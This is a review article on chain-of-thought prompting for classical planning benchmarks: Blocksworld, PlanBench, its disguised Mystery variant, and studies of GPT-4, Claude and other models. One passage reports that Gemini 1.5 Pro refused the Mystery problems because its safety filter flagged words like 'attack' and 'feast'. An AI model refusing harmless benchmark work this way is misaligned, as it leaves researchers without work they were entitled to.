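# Chain-of-Thought Prompting on Classical Planning Benchmarks: Blocksworld and PlanBench

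## Planning problems, disguised names and chain-of-thought prompts

In classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with fixed, predictable results. A solution is a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, a popular example, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build stacks. Chain-of-thought prompting comes from research on large language models, which are programs that write text one word after another. The user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or gives it solved examples that contain such steps. Since 2022, experiments have tested whether models plan better when a user shows them how to solve a planning problem step by step.

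Planning is a good place to ask this because a program can check any proposed plan exactly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) also point out in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that most chain-of-thought studies use fixed question sets, so researchers can't make the problems systematically larger, and models may well have seen the questions during training. New Blocksworld problems are easy to generate at any size.

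When a model gives a sensible answer to a common-sense planning question, it is hard to tell whether it worked the plan out or recalled something similar from its training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) begins its case for a new benchmark with this concern.

### States, actions and valid plans

The formal definition is short. A state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), added facts (which it makes true) and deleted facts (which it makes false). An action applies in state s if all its preconditions are in s, and performing it produces a new state:

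s′ = (s minus the deleted facts) plus the added facts

An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. A problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end but need not describe the whole final state. A plan is valid if, starting from the initial state, each action applies in the state left by the previous one, and the final state contains every goal fact.

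Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. According to Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), Drew McDermott and a committee created it for the first international planning competition, which five programs entered in Pittsburgh in 1998. Its syntax resembles that of the programming language Lisp, and it includes STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. In the language's manual, *PDDL*, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped it would encourage standard problem sets and measured comparisons between planners. This largely happened, so tests for language models could borrow both the problems and the checking software.

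Blocksworld has four actions and needs only five kinds of fact to describe a state. A block can be on another block, on the table, clear (nothing on top of it and not in the hand) or in the hand, and the hand can be empty.

| Action | Preconditions | Added facts | Deleted facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
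| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

In PDDL, with question marks for variables and "not" for deletion, the third row becomes:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
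  :effect (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

### A three-block problem

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is by itself on the table. The goal, a single tower with A on B and B on C, can be reached in six actions.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
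| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on table; A and B clear; holding C |
| 2 | put-down C | A, B and C on table; all three clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up B | A and C on table; A and C clear; holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick-up A | B on C; C on table; B clear; holding A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

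The problem is small, but a solver that takes the goals one at a time has to undo some of its work. B and C are both clear at the start, so the solver can put B on C immediately, but C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of a three-block tower. If it starts with "A on B" instead, it moves C to the table and A onto B, and then has to take A off again before it can move B. To avoid this, the solver must move C to the table first, then B onto C, and then A onto B.

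No valid plan has fewer than six actions. All three blocks have to move, including C, because A cannot move while C is on top of it. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. Longer valid plans are easy to find. Adding "pick-up B, put-down B" to the start gives an eight-action plan that is still valid, although the extra actions achieve nothing.

In Blocksworld, finding any valid plan is very different from finding a shortest one. A planner can solve any problem without search by taking every stack apart, putting all the blocks on the table, and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Stechly and colleagues note that this method never takes more than twice as many actions as the shortest plan. On the problem above, it happens to give the six-action plan. Finding the shortest plan requires working out which blocks can stay where they are.

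Most of these experiments check plans with the program that Howey, Long and Fox (2004) described in *VAL*. They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it had several thousand plans to check. VAL reads the domain, the problem and a plan, then follows the same steps as in the table above. Starting from the initial state, it tests each action's preconditions, removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when VAL reaches it, and valid if the goal also holds in the final state.

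Without step 2, the six-action plan fails at "pick-up B" because the hand is still holding C from step 1. VAL rejects the plan at that point and can also give advice on repairing it, in this case that the hand must be empty. If the full plan is cut off after step 4, every action applies, but A is still on the table, so VAL rejects this plan too. VAL's verdict doesn't show whether a shorter plan exists. To check that, a tester needs the length of an optimal plan from a planner.

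### The same problem in other words

Names like "stack" and "table" carry a lot of information that the formal definition does not need. A language model has been trained on much text about stacking things, and might produce a decent plan from that alone. Researchers can test this possibility by changing the names.

Planning researchers were disguising names in test problems before language models existed. McDermott wrote a domain called Mystery for the 1998 competition, with meaningless names for its objects and actions. *AIPS Competitions*, a web page on the early contests, describes the two mystery domains used there as logistics problems in disguise. The Arizona State University group behind PlanBench borrowed the idea but disguised Blocksworld instead. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that they chose Blocksworld because they had already tested models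 on it and wanted results they could compare.

Their best-known version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses ordinary English words unrelated to blocks. For actions, "pick-up" becomes "attack", "put-down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". For facts, "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "hand empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on top of" becomes "craves". PlanBench's published prompts use this mapping throughout, and *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the same nine pairs.

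In this vocabulary the three-block problem starts with object c craving object a. Objects a and b have "planet", objects b and c have "province", and there is harmony. The goal is that object a craves object b and object b craves object c. The plan reads:

```
feast object c from object a
succumb object c
attack object b
overcome object b from object c
attack object a
overcome object a from object b
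```

The steps match the earlier plan one for one. PlanBench also has a version that uses random strings as names, now usually called Randomized Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) prints a prompt for this version. In that prompt's vocabulary, the first action of this plan would be "wio5amhq7814n006 object_2 object_0", if object_2 stands for C and object_0 for A.

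Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a search program that takes PDDL as input. The planner only tests whether symbols are in a set, removes symbols and adds them. If each old name gets exactly one new name, and no two old names share one, then a renamed precondition is in the renamed state exactly when the original precondition is in the original state, and the renamed action leads to the renamed next state. Applying this to each action in turn shows that a plan is valid for the original problem if and only if the renamed plan is valid for the renamed problem. Renaming can at most cause a planner that breaks ties alphabetically to return a different valid plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues ran the planner Fast Downward in 2024, it solved all 600 problems in the ordinary, Mystery and random-string versions, with the same reported average time of 0.265 seconds for each version.

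Renaming makes the problems much harder for language models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and under 5% of the disguised ones. The gap is probably not a reliable measure of how much of the score came from recall, since the disguise changes more than one thing.

The words "attack" and "feast" have misleading meanings of their own. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous content. Random strings avoid that trouble, but copying sixteen-character strings without error is a small task in itself. The English around the names changes too. PlanBench describes ordinary Blocksworld conversationally ("I can only pick up a block if..."), while the Mystery prompt lists, for each action, which facts must be true and which become true or false. If anything, the Mystery prompt is more complete.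 Some later work uses blander names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also has a test called Mystery-Blocksworld, but its renamed facts and actions look like "pred7" and "act3".

Models can also recognise a domain despite its disguised names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) examined the written reasoning of recent Gemini models on disguised problems. The models consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never recognised four other domains, including Rovers and Miconic. A good score on disguised Blocksworld therefore no longer shows that a model solved the problems without using its knowledge of blocks. A poor score is easier to interpret, because it shows that the method the model used with the ordinary names does not work on the formal structure alone.

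### PlanBench

PlanBench first appeared in 2022, and the 2023 paper describes an enlarged version with about 26,250 prompts. Its two starting domains are Blocksworld, with 600 main instances, and Logistics, with 285. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Both domains also come in disguised versions.

Only two of PlanBench's eight kinds of task are planning in the full sense: producing any valid plan and producing an optimal one. In Blocksworld every action takes one minute, so an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. The other six are simpler exercises about actions and their results. A model has to check a proposed plan and identify its first fault, predict the state after a series of actions, or recognize a reworded goal as one it has already seen solved. It also has to reuse part of an earlier plan, continue a pattern that a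 fixed program generated, and replan after an unexpected change. In Blocksworld, the replanning test stops a plan while the hand is holding a block, puts that block on a random clear block and asks for a new plan from that state.

In one of the printed examples, GPT-4's answer succeeds as a generated plan but fails under the rules for optimal plans. The red block starts on the blue block, the yellow block starts on the orange block, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, unnecessarily moved red to the table, and then put orange on red, taking six actions where four would do.

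A standard prompt describes the actions and their restrictions in plain English, gives one solved example (an initial state, a goal and a plan), and ends with a new initial state and goal with the plan left blank. This is a one-shot prompt; a zero-shot prompt leaves out the solved example. The example shows a finished plan without the reasoning behind it, so this kind of one-shot prompting is not chain-of-thought prompting.

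The group has also tested prompts in PDDL. In their early tests, ordinary language models did better in English, so they usually report the English scores. But English can be ambiguous. In one later test, OpenAI's o1-preview defended a wrong answer by arguing that a was "on top of" c because a was on b and b was on c, which is a fair reading of the English but false in Blocksworld. The researchers had already switched that test's prompts to PDDL to rule out such quibbles.

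Before VAL can check an answer written in English, PlanBench's software translates each line back into a PDDL action by matching it against templates. If the software cannot extract a plan, it counts the problem as failed. VAL never passes an invalid plan, but the translation step could miss a valid one that the model wrote in an odd format, so a low score may partly reflect formatting problems.

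Most comparisons use one part of PlanBench, a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. The problems are small enough for a planner to try every arrangement, since three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways and five blocks in 501. Keeping the set fixed makes a 2022 model comparable with a 2024 one, but it also gives the problems more time to appear in training data. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2024 that results on a static set like this are at best an upper bound on a model's ability.

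### Showing a model the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google proposed the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Language models already did better on many tasks when the prompt included a few questions with their answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the working to those answers. In their example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt shows the steps leading to it: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then tends to answer the next question in the same style.

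On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, eight such examples raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more and were largest on the harder problems.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, to test whether the extra computation was enough. In another, it gave the working after the answer. Both variants did about as well as ordinary prompting, so the steps seem to help because the model writes them first and the answer then depends on them.

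Two of their tests are closer to planning than the mathematics problems are. In one, the model reads who flips a coin and who does not, then says whether it is still heads up. In the other, it joins the last letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). The examples for the letter task had two words, and with chain-of-thought prompts PaLM could also handle some names of three and four words, where ordinary prompting failed. This was the main evidence that a model could apply a demonstrated method to longer problems, but it is thin, since four words is not much longer than two and accuracy fell. The paper acknowledges that these were toy tasks, in which the examples already contain the whole solution and the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols.

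Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the examples were not strictly necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and fed the question and the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On a task of following three objects through a series of swaps, which requires keeping track of a changing state, it rose from 31.3% to 52.4%. Accuracy on questions of everyday knowledge did not improve. Eight worked examples still gave higher accuracy than the added sentence, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

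Both methods change only the prompt, not the model. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), to write long reasoning before it answers. A plain language model, such as GPT-4, has not had this training.

Wei and colleagues wrote that models can learn from a few natural-language examples of a task. They left open whether the network was "reasoning", and warned that nothing guarantees a correct chain. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) went further in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, claiming that a prompt can teach a model an algorithm. With very detailed examples, they cut errors about ninefold on long additions and about tenfold on parity (whether a list holds an odd or even number of ones), compared with the best earlier prompts. Stechly and colleagues describe the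 common intuition behind the method as the idea that the examples demonstrate a procedure and the model learns it.

Kojima's result doesn't quite fit the claim that worked examples help by teaching the model a procedure. A prompt without examples demonstrates no procedure, so at least some of the benefit must come from writing any sensible steps. Learning a procedure might still explain the rest, and Blocksworld is a fair test of that. The main test doesn't require the shortest plan, so a model can unstack everything and rebuild from the bottom. This procedure is simple to state and works for any number of blocks. A model that had learned it from examples with three blocks would also solve problems with ten or twenty, only with longer answers.

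## 2022 to mid-2024: plain prompts and worked examples on PlanBench

The first scores were very low. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) gave three models a description of Blocksworld, one solved problem and a new problem. GPT-3 produced 3 valid plans in 500 attempts, and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, produced 1 in 200. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did best with 25 in 500, or 5%. The same model had improved sharply on arithmetic when Kojima and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt.

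The models did much better when they could copy the example's whole plan. In one task, the new problem was the solved example with its goal facts reordered, so the same plan worked. GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both solved about 77% of these problems. In another task, the model needed only the first part of the example's plan. GPT-3 solved none of the 500 problems, and text-davinci-002 solved 72.

To check that the problems were as easy as they look, the group gave 50 people one problem each. The participants read the same rules as the models and worked through a practice problem. They then wrote a plan in their own words and re-entered it by picking actions from a list. Valid plans earned a bonus. Thirty-nine people (78%) succeeded, and 35 of those found a shortest plan, though they weren't asked to. With only 50 people, the true success rate could be from about 65% to 87%. The practice problem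 and the list of actions gave people some help that the models lacked, but probably not enough to explain the size of the gap between people and models.

### Five prompts for GPT-4

By 2023 the group had GPT-4 and the 600-instance test set. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* compared five prompts. Four of them paired either English or PDDL with either one solved example or none. The fifth was a chain-of-thought prompt in English, with one example that explained every action.

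In the three-block problem from the previous section, the plan starts by unstacking C from A. An example in this style would first list the current state (C on A, A and B on the table, B and C clear, hand empty). It would then show that the action is allowed because C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. Next, it would give the new state, with C in the hand and A clear, and go on to the next action. A short explanation of what makes a plan correct followed the example, and GPT-4 had to answer in the same format.

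The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved with each prompt in a single run at temperature 0, which makes the model's output as repeatable as possible.

| Prompt | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, no example | 210 (34.6%) | 1 (0.16%) |
| English, one example | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) |
| English, one example with states and reasons | 214 (35.6%) | 54 (9%) |
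| PDDL, no example | 106 (17.6%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| PDDL, one example | 75 (12.5%) | 17 (2.8%) |

These are the published percentages, though 210 out of 600 is really 35.0%.

On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved eight more problems with the chain-of-thought prompt than with the plain example, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 54 instead of 26. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes this as no significant improvement, which seems too strong. If the two runs were independent samples, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The gain is real but small, and GPT-4 still failed on 91% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

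It is unclear why the prompt helped only with the disguised names. GPT-4 may already produce likely-looking moves when the names are familiar, and make little use of the states it writes down. When they are unfamiliar, it has only the stated rules to work from, so writing out the facts may help more. The experiment can't confirm this because VAL checked the actions and not the written states. The prompt also added both the annotations and the explanation of correctness, so either could have produced the gain.

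On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans often left out an action that the goal required, which is a more basic failure than misplacing a step. The study also marked the plans under much looser rules, in which any action is allowed at any time and no fact ever becomes false. Under these rules, a plan to put A on B passes if "stack A on B" appears anywhere in it. About 39% of the plans still failed.

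Logistics was harder still. GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems when the English prompt included an example and 15 when it did not. The study did not test the annotated prompt on Logistics.

Fine-tuning helped GPT-3, an older model, more than any prompt had. The group trained it further on 800 Blocksworld problems with their plans and held back another 200 for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 separate test problems, or about 20%, while the original GPT-3 solved 6 when given one example. The group described the impact as limited. Although the number solved rose twentyfold, it remained well below GPT-4's result without Blocksworld training of this kind.

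### When a worked example lowers the score

In September 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues published scores for ten plain language models on the same 600 problems, with and without a solved example.

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 47.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 48.1% | 0% | 1.3% |
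| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 57.6% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.1% | 23% | 0.16% | 0.83% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 0% | 0.83% |
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 34.3% | 0.16% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 34.2% | 12.6% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.8% | 16.8% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.8% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0% | 0.4% |

Gemini 1 Pro's Mystery scores come from 500 problems, and Gemini 1.5 Pro has none because of the safety refusals described earlier.

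On ordinary Blocksworld, eight of the ten models scored lower with the example. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each solved only four fewer problems, but the other six solved between 42 and 129 fewer. LLaMA 3 70B dropped the most, from 205 solved problems to 76. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1 Pro improved. On Mystery Blocksworld the example never lowered a score and usually raised it, though no model reached 5%.

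The drop is surprising if examples teach a method, because a model that learned something about planning from a solved problem shouldn't do worse on the next one. Valmeekam and colleagues report the drop but don't explain it. One possible reason is that an example affects the form of an answer as well as its content.

An example in the prompt can help a weak model because it shows the format that PlanBench's software expects. That may be why Gemini 1 Pro went from solving 3 problems to solving 68. If the example gives only a list of actions, it may make a stronger model less likely to write out its reasoning before it answers.

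The instructions may have had a similar effect. The zero-shot prompt that the group gave to o1-preview, printed in the 2024 paper, ends with "Just give the actions in the plan." If the plain models received the same instruction, even their zero-shot scores come from a prompt that discouraged step-by-step reasoning. Those scores would be a fair baseline for chain-of-thought prompting, but they might understate what the models could do when free to write at length.

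*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts with many solved problems instead of just one.

### Giving GPT-4 the translation

GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and language models are generally good at translating between equivalent descriptions. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the meanings of the words in Mystery Blocksworld, reasoning that a model able to combine these two skills should then do much better.

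Their prompt gives the usual Mystery rules, then suggests thinking of the objects as lettered blocks that one hand stacks on a table. It lists the Blocksworld meaning of every term, says the model can work in those terms, and twice reminds it to translate the answer back. GPT-4 reached 10%, but the paper doesn't report how many problems this figure is based on.

The 10% score is better than the 4.3% GPT-4 scored with an example and no translation, but far below its 35% on the ordinary problems. If GPT-4 had translated each problem, solved it at its usual rate and translated the plan back, translation mistakes must have ruined about seven in ten of its correct plans. That seems like a lot for a dictionary of nine terms and plans of at most about 16 steps.

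The test therefore makes it unlikely that GPT-4 failed only because it couldn't tell that the problem was about blocks, but it doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. GPT-4 was told only that it "may find it helpful" to translate, so it may not have done so consistently. It also had to read the problem and write its answer in the misleading vocabulary. A more informative test would use one request to translate the problem, a second to solve it in ordinary words, and a program to convert the plan back. A score near 35% would then mean that GPT-4 could translate and solve the problems separately but failed to combine the two in one answer.

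### Familiar text or unfair words

The Arizona State group's explanation is that plain language models work by "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model produces a plan by adapting text that resembles the prompt, and the names in the problem lead it to the right text. If a model reasoned from the rules instead, the names of the actions would not affect its performance.

The PDDL scores from 2023 are some of the better evidence for this, because the renaming is essentially the only difference between the ordinary and Mystery prompts in PDDL, while the English prompts also differ in other ways. With the Mystery prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 3 problems without an example, down from 106, and 17 with one, down from 75.

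Progress between 2023 and 2024 also fits the retrieval account, because the gains seem to have depended on familiar names. The best score on ordinary Blocksworld rose from about 35% to 62.6%, while scores on Mystery Blocksworld stayed under 5% with the same kinds of prompt. With one example, Claude 3 Opus solved 83 more ordinary problems than GPT-4 but only 8 Mystery problems, compared with GPT-4's 26.

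The results were similar when the 2023 study gave GPT-4's plans, including the wrong ones, to LPG, a planner that starts from a proposed plan and repairs it. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. Part of this saving must come from the plans that were already valid. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans did not shorten the search, which took 16.1 steps with them and 15.8 without.

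In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a fine-tuned planner that had never seen disguised names in training produced no valid or even executable plans on the disguised test set. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write the original Blocksworld actions. The paper also offers a more optimistic interpretation, that the model had linked the disguised domain to the original one. A plan in the wrong vocabulary scores zero even if it would be correct after translation, so the score doesn't show which interpretation is right.

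In 2023, the group also retested text-davinci-002 only on problems it had already solved, using a different example in the prompt. Accuracy could not improve on these problems, so some drop was almost certain. The drop they found is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds for their interpretation, which was that the model was pattern matching.

The main objection to the retrieval account is that Mystery Blocksworld is an unfair test, because its wording might mislead a model that understands the structure well enough. For most of the disguised problems, GPT-3.5 answered that there was no solution, which looks more like confusion about the task than a failed search for a plan.

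With one example, GPT-4 solved only 12 problems when the names were random strings, compared with 26 when they were misleading words. This is some evidence against blaming the meanings of words like "attack" and "feast" for most of the drop, but it doesn't fully answer the objection because long random strings bring difficulties of their own.

The choice of names could still matter a lot. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty alternative sets of names. One replaces "stack" and "unstack" with "connect" and "disconnect", which almost hint at the original actions. Another uses "release" for picking up a block and "grasp" for putting it down, the reverse of what the words mean. A third uses invented words such as "flixate" and "grample". A score with PlanBench's vocabulary may not carry over to other sets of names.

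In a cleaner experiment from October 2026, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a plain language model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems in PDDL five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless tokens each time.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Only the names in the problems changed, so they account for the drop of 27.5 percentage points. The model attempted every problem, and its additional failures were malformed actions or actions the current state did not allow. The drop supports the Arizona State group's claim that plain models depend on familiar vocabulary. But Qwen still solved 40% of the problems without familiar names, which is hard to explain if a plain model can only retrieve plans by their wording.

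The 40% is not directly comparable with the near-zero scores on PlanBench. The model was newer than GPT-4 and was instructed to reason through the state changes. The problems were also easier. They came from a pool of 126, of which half could be solved in four actions or fewer and 15 needed no action. With only 40 problems tested, the error ranges are wide, running from 52% to 80% for the original names and from 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version.

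The 50 human participants were tested only on ordinary Blocksworld, so the study has no human score for the Mystery version. People might well do worse on that version too, at least if they couldn't write down what each word means. The group argues that real reasoning should still work when the names change. This is true of a planner such as Fast Downward, but none of these studies tested how far it is true of people.

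The evidence supports a limited version of the retrieval account. Plain models relied heavily on familiar names, and better scores on ordinary Blocksworld did not bring comparable gains on the disguised problems. But these results don't show that the models could only retrieve. Only the annotated prompt in these tests showed GPT-4 how to track a changing state, and it used a single example. Stechly and colleagues followed up in May 2024 with prompts that spelled out the solution procedure in varying detail.

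## May 2024: the controlled test of chain-of-thought prompts on Blocksworld

Stechly and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach a model a procedure that it can apply to larger problems. They wrote five chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld, ranging from a general request to think step by step to a recipe for one small class of problems, and tried them on problems with more and more blocks. The first version of the paper came out in May 2024, and the final version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

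The experiment used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, all plain language models.

### Five prompts, from general to narrow

| Prompt | What it gives the model | Problems the method covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | A request to think step by step | Any question |
| Progression proof | Solved examples that justify every action | Any problem in PDDL |
| Universal algorithm | Examples of taking every stack apart and rebuilding | Any Blocksworld problem |
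| Stacking | Examples of building one stack from blocks on the table | Problems of exactly that kind |
| Lexicographic stacking | The same, with the blocks in alphabetical order | A small part of those problems |

The first prompt uses "Let's think step by step", the sentence that Kojima and colleagues made famous. The second uses the kind of annotation that made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance on ordinary Blocksworld in 2023. In planning, "progression" means working out the next state from the current one, so each example amounts to a proof that its plan works.

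Suppose blocks A, B, C and D are all on the table, and the goal is to have D on A, A on C and C on B. In the progression-proof style, a solution would begin roughly like this:

```
State: A, B, C and D are on the table and clear. The hand is empty.
Action: pick up C.
Reason: C is clear, C is on the table and the hand is empty.
New state: The hand holds C. A, B and D are on the table and clear.
Action: stack C on B.
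Reason: The hand holds C, and B is clear.
New state: C is on B. B, A and D are on the table.
           C, A and D are clear. The hand is empty.
```

In the stacking style, the explanation is mostly about the order of the blocks:

```
From the bottom up, the goal stack is B, C, A, D.
B is at the bottom, so it stays on the table.
C goes on B: pick up C, stack C on B.
A goes on C: pick up A, stack A on C.
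D goes on A: pick up D, stack D on A.
```

The first version explains why the hand can pick up C but gives no reason for starting with C instead of A or D, which the hand could also pick up. Someone who fully understood this version could check any Blocksworld plan and still not know how to find one. The second version explains the choice. A universal-algorithm example also explains it, after a first stage in which the solver takes apart every existing stack.

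The lexicographic prompt leaves the model little to decide, because if the goal stack always follows the alphabet, the model can get the order right by following alphabetical order, without reading the goal closely.

### 261 problems with nothing in the way

Stechly and colleagues compared the prompts on the same 261 "table-to-stack" problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. These are about the easiest problems in Blocksworld, because no block is ever in the way. The solver reads the order from the goal, leaves the bottom block where it is and adds the others from the bottom up. Each block except the bottom one takes two actions, so a stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, which is 6 for four blocks and 16 for nine.

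Table-to-stack problems are simple enough to solve with a single line of steps, so the need to explore alternatives can't explain the models' failures on them. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought prompting suits planning badly because it encourages a single line of steps, while many planning problems require the solver to explore several options and back out of wrong ones. This criticism is fair for harder problems.

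GPT-4's results were as follows. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Valid plans | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, no reasoning requested | 3.83% | 10 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 4.98% | 13 |
| Progression proof | 6.89% | 18 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 134 |
| Stacking | 59.3% | 155 |

The two most general prompts barely helped. GPT-4 solved three more problems when asked to think step by step, and eight more with the progression proof (18 instead of 10). If the runs were independent samples, a difference as large as eight problems would occur by chance about one time in eight. These small gains fit the 2023 result on the ordinary problems.

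GPT-4 solved under 4% of these easy problems with no help, whereas it had solved about 35% of PlanBench's ordinary ones. The likely reason is that PlanBench's set stops at five blocks, while this experiment deliberately included taller stacks. The percentages in the table are averages over problems of different sizes, so a set with more short stacks would have given higher percentages.

The universal algorithm raised the number of solved problems from 10 to 134, and the narrower stacking prompt raised it to 155. Claude 3 Opus solved 37.1% of the problems with the universal algorithm but only 24.5% with the stacking prompt.

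### Did the prompts have to be narrow?

The paper's main conclusion is that chain-of-thought prompts help meaningfully only when they are, in the words of its abstract, "exceedingly specific to their problem class". The results on the 261 problems don't support this very well. The stacking prompt helped GPT-4 solve 145 more problems. The universal algorithm, which works on every Blocksworld problem, helped it solve 124 more, or about 86% of that gain.

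On Claude 3 Opus, the broader prompt was more accurate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 times. On GPT-4, the stacking prompt's lead is less certain, since chance alone would produce it about once in 16 times. These figures are rough because all the prompts were tested on the same problems. The paper gives no error bars, as Stechly and colleagues acknowledge in the conference's checklist. Still, these results don't suggest that accuracy rises steadily as a prompt gets narrower.

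Whether the examples show how to choose the next action probably better separates the prompts that worked from those that didn't. The universal algorithm and the stacking prompt both show this, and both worked. The progression proof only shows how to check an action, and it barely helped.

In the paper's defense, the 51.3% score doesn't show that GPT-4 learned the whole universal algorithm. A table-to-stack problem has no stacks to take apart, so the first half of the algorithm is unnecessary, and the second half is the same as the stacking procedure. A model that used only the rebuilding stage of the universal prompt would score just as well.

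The chain-of-thought prompts brought little gain on general Blocksworld problems, where blocks can start in stacks. This result is the strongest part of the paper's case, because the universal algorithm solves all of those problems too, and a model that could carry it out would have improved on them.

Length may explain some of the difference. Turning a five-block stack into a completely different one by this method takes 16 actions, eight to dismantle the old stack and eight to build the new one. A nine-block table-to-stack problem takes the same number. The model must also keep track of which block is on top as it dismantles the stack, which a table-to-stack problem never requires. So a model could have learned the right method and still do much worse on general problems. It is unclear whether this accounts for the whole gap.

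The abstract also describes a "sharp tradeoff" between how much a prompt helps and how much human work goes into writing correct examples. The progression proof takes little human work, because a program can annotate any valid plan from the action definitions alone. Writing the universal prompt requires knowing a method that solves every problem in the domain. Anyone who knows such a method could put it in a short program and get valid plans every time, so the prompt has little practical use in Blocksworld. Many other planning domains have no comparably simple method to demonstrate.

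Without an example, Claude 3 Opus solved far more of PlanBench's ordinary problems than GPT-4, but GPT-4 did better on the table-to-stack problems when given either the universal algorithm or the stacking prompt. Neither view easily explains this reversal. Solving short problems unaided and following a demonstrated method through a long one may be fairly separate abilities. The wording of the prompts may also have happened to suit GPT-4.

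### Errors that add up

Stechly and colleagues report that the gains from even the good prompts deteriorated quickly as the requested stack grew taller than the stacks in the examples. They take this as evidence that the models had not learned a general procedure.

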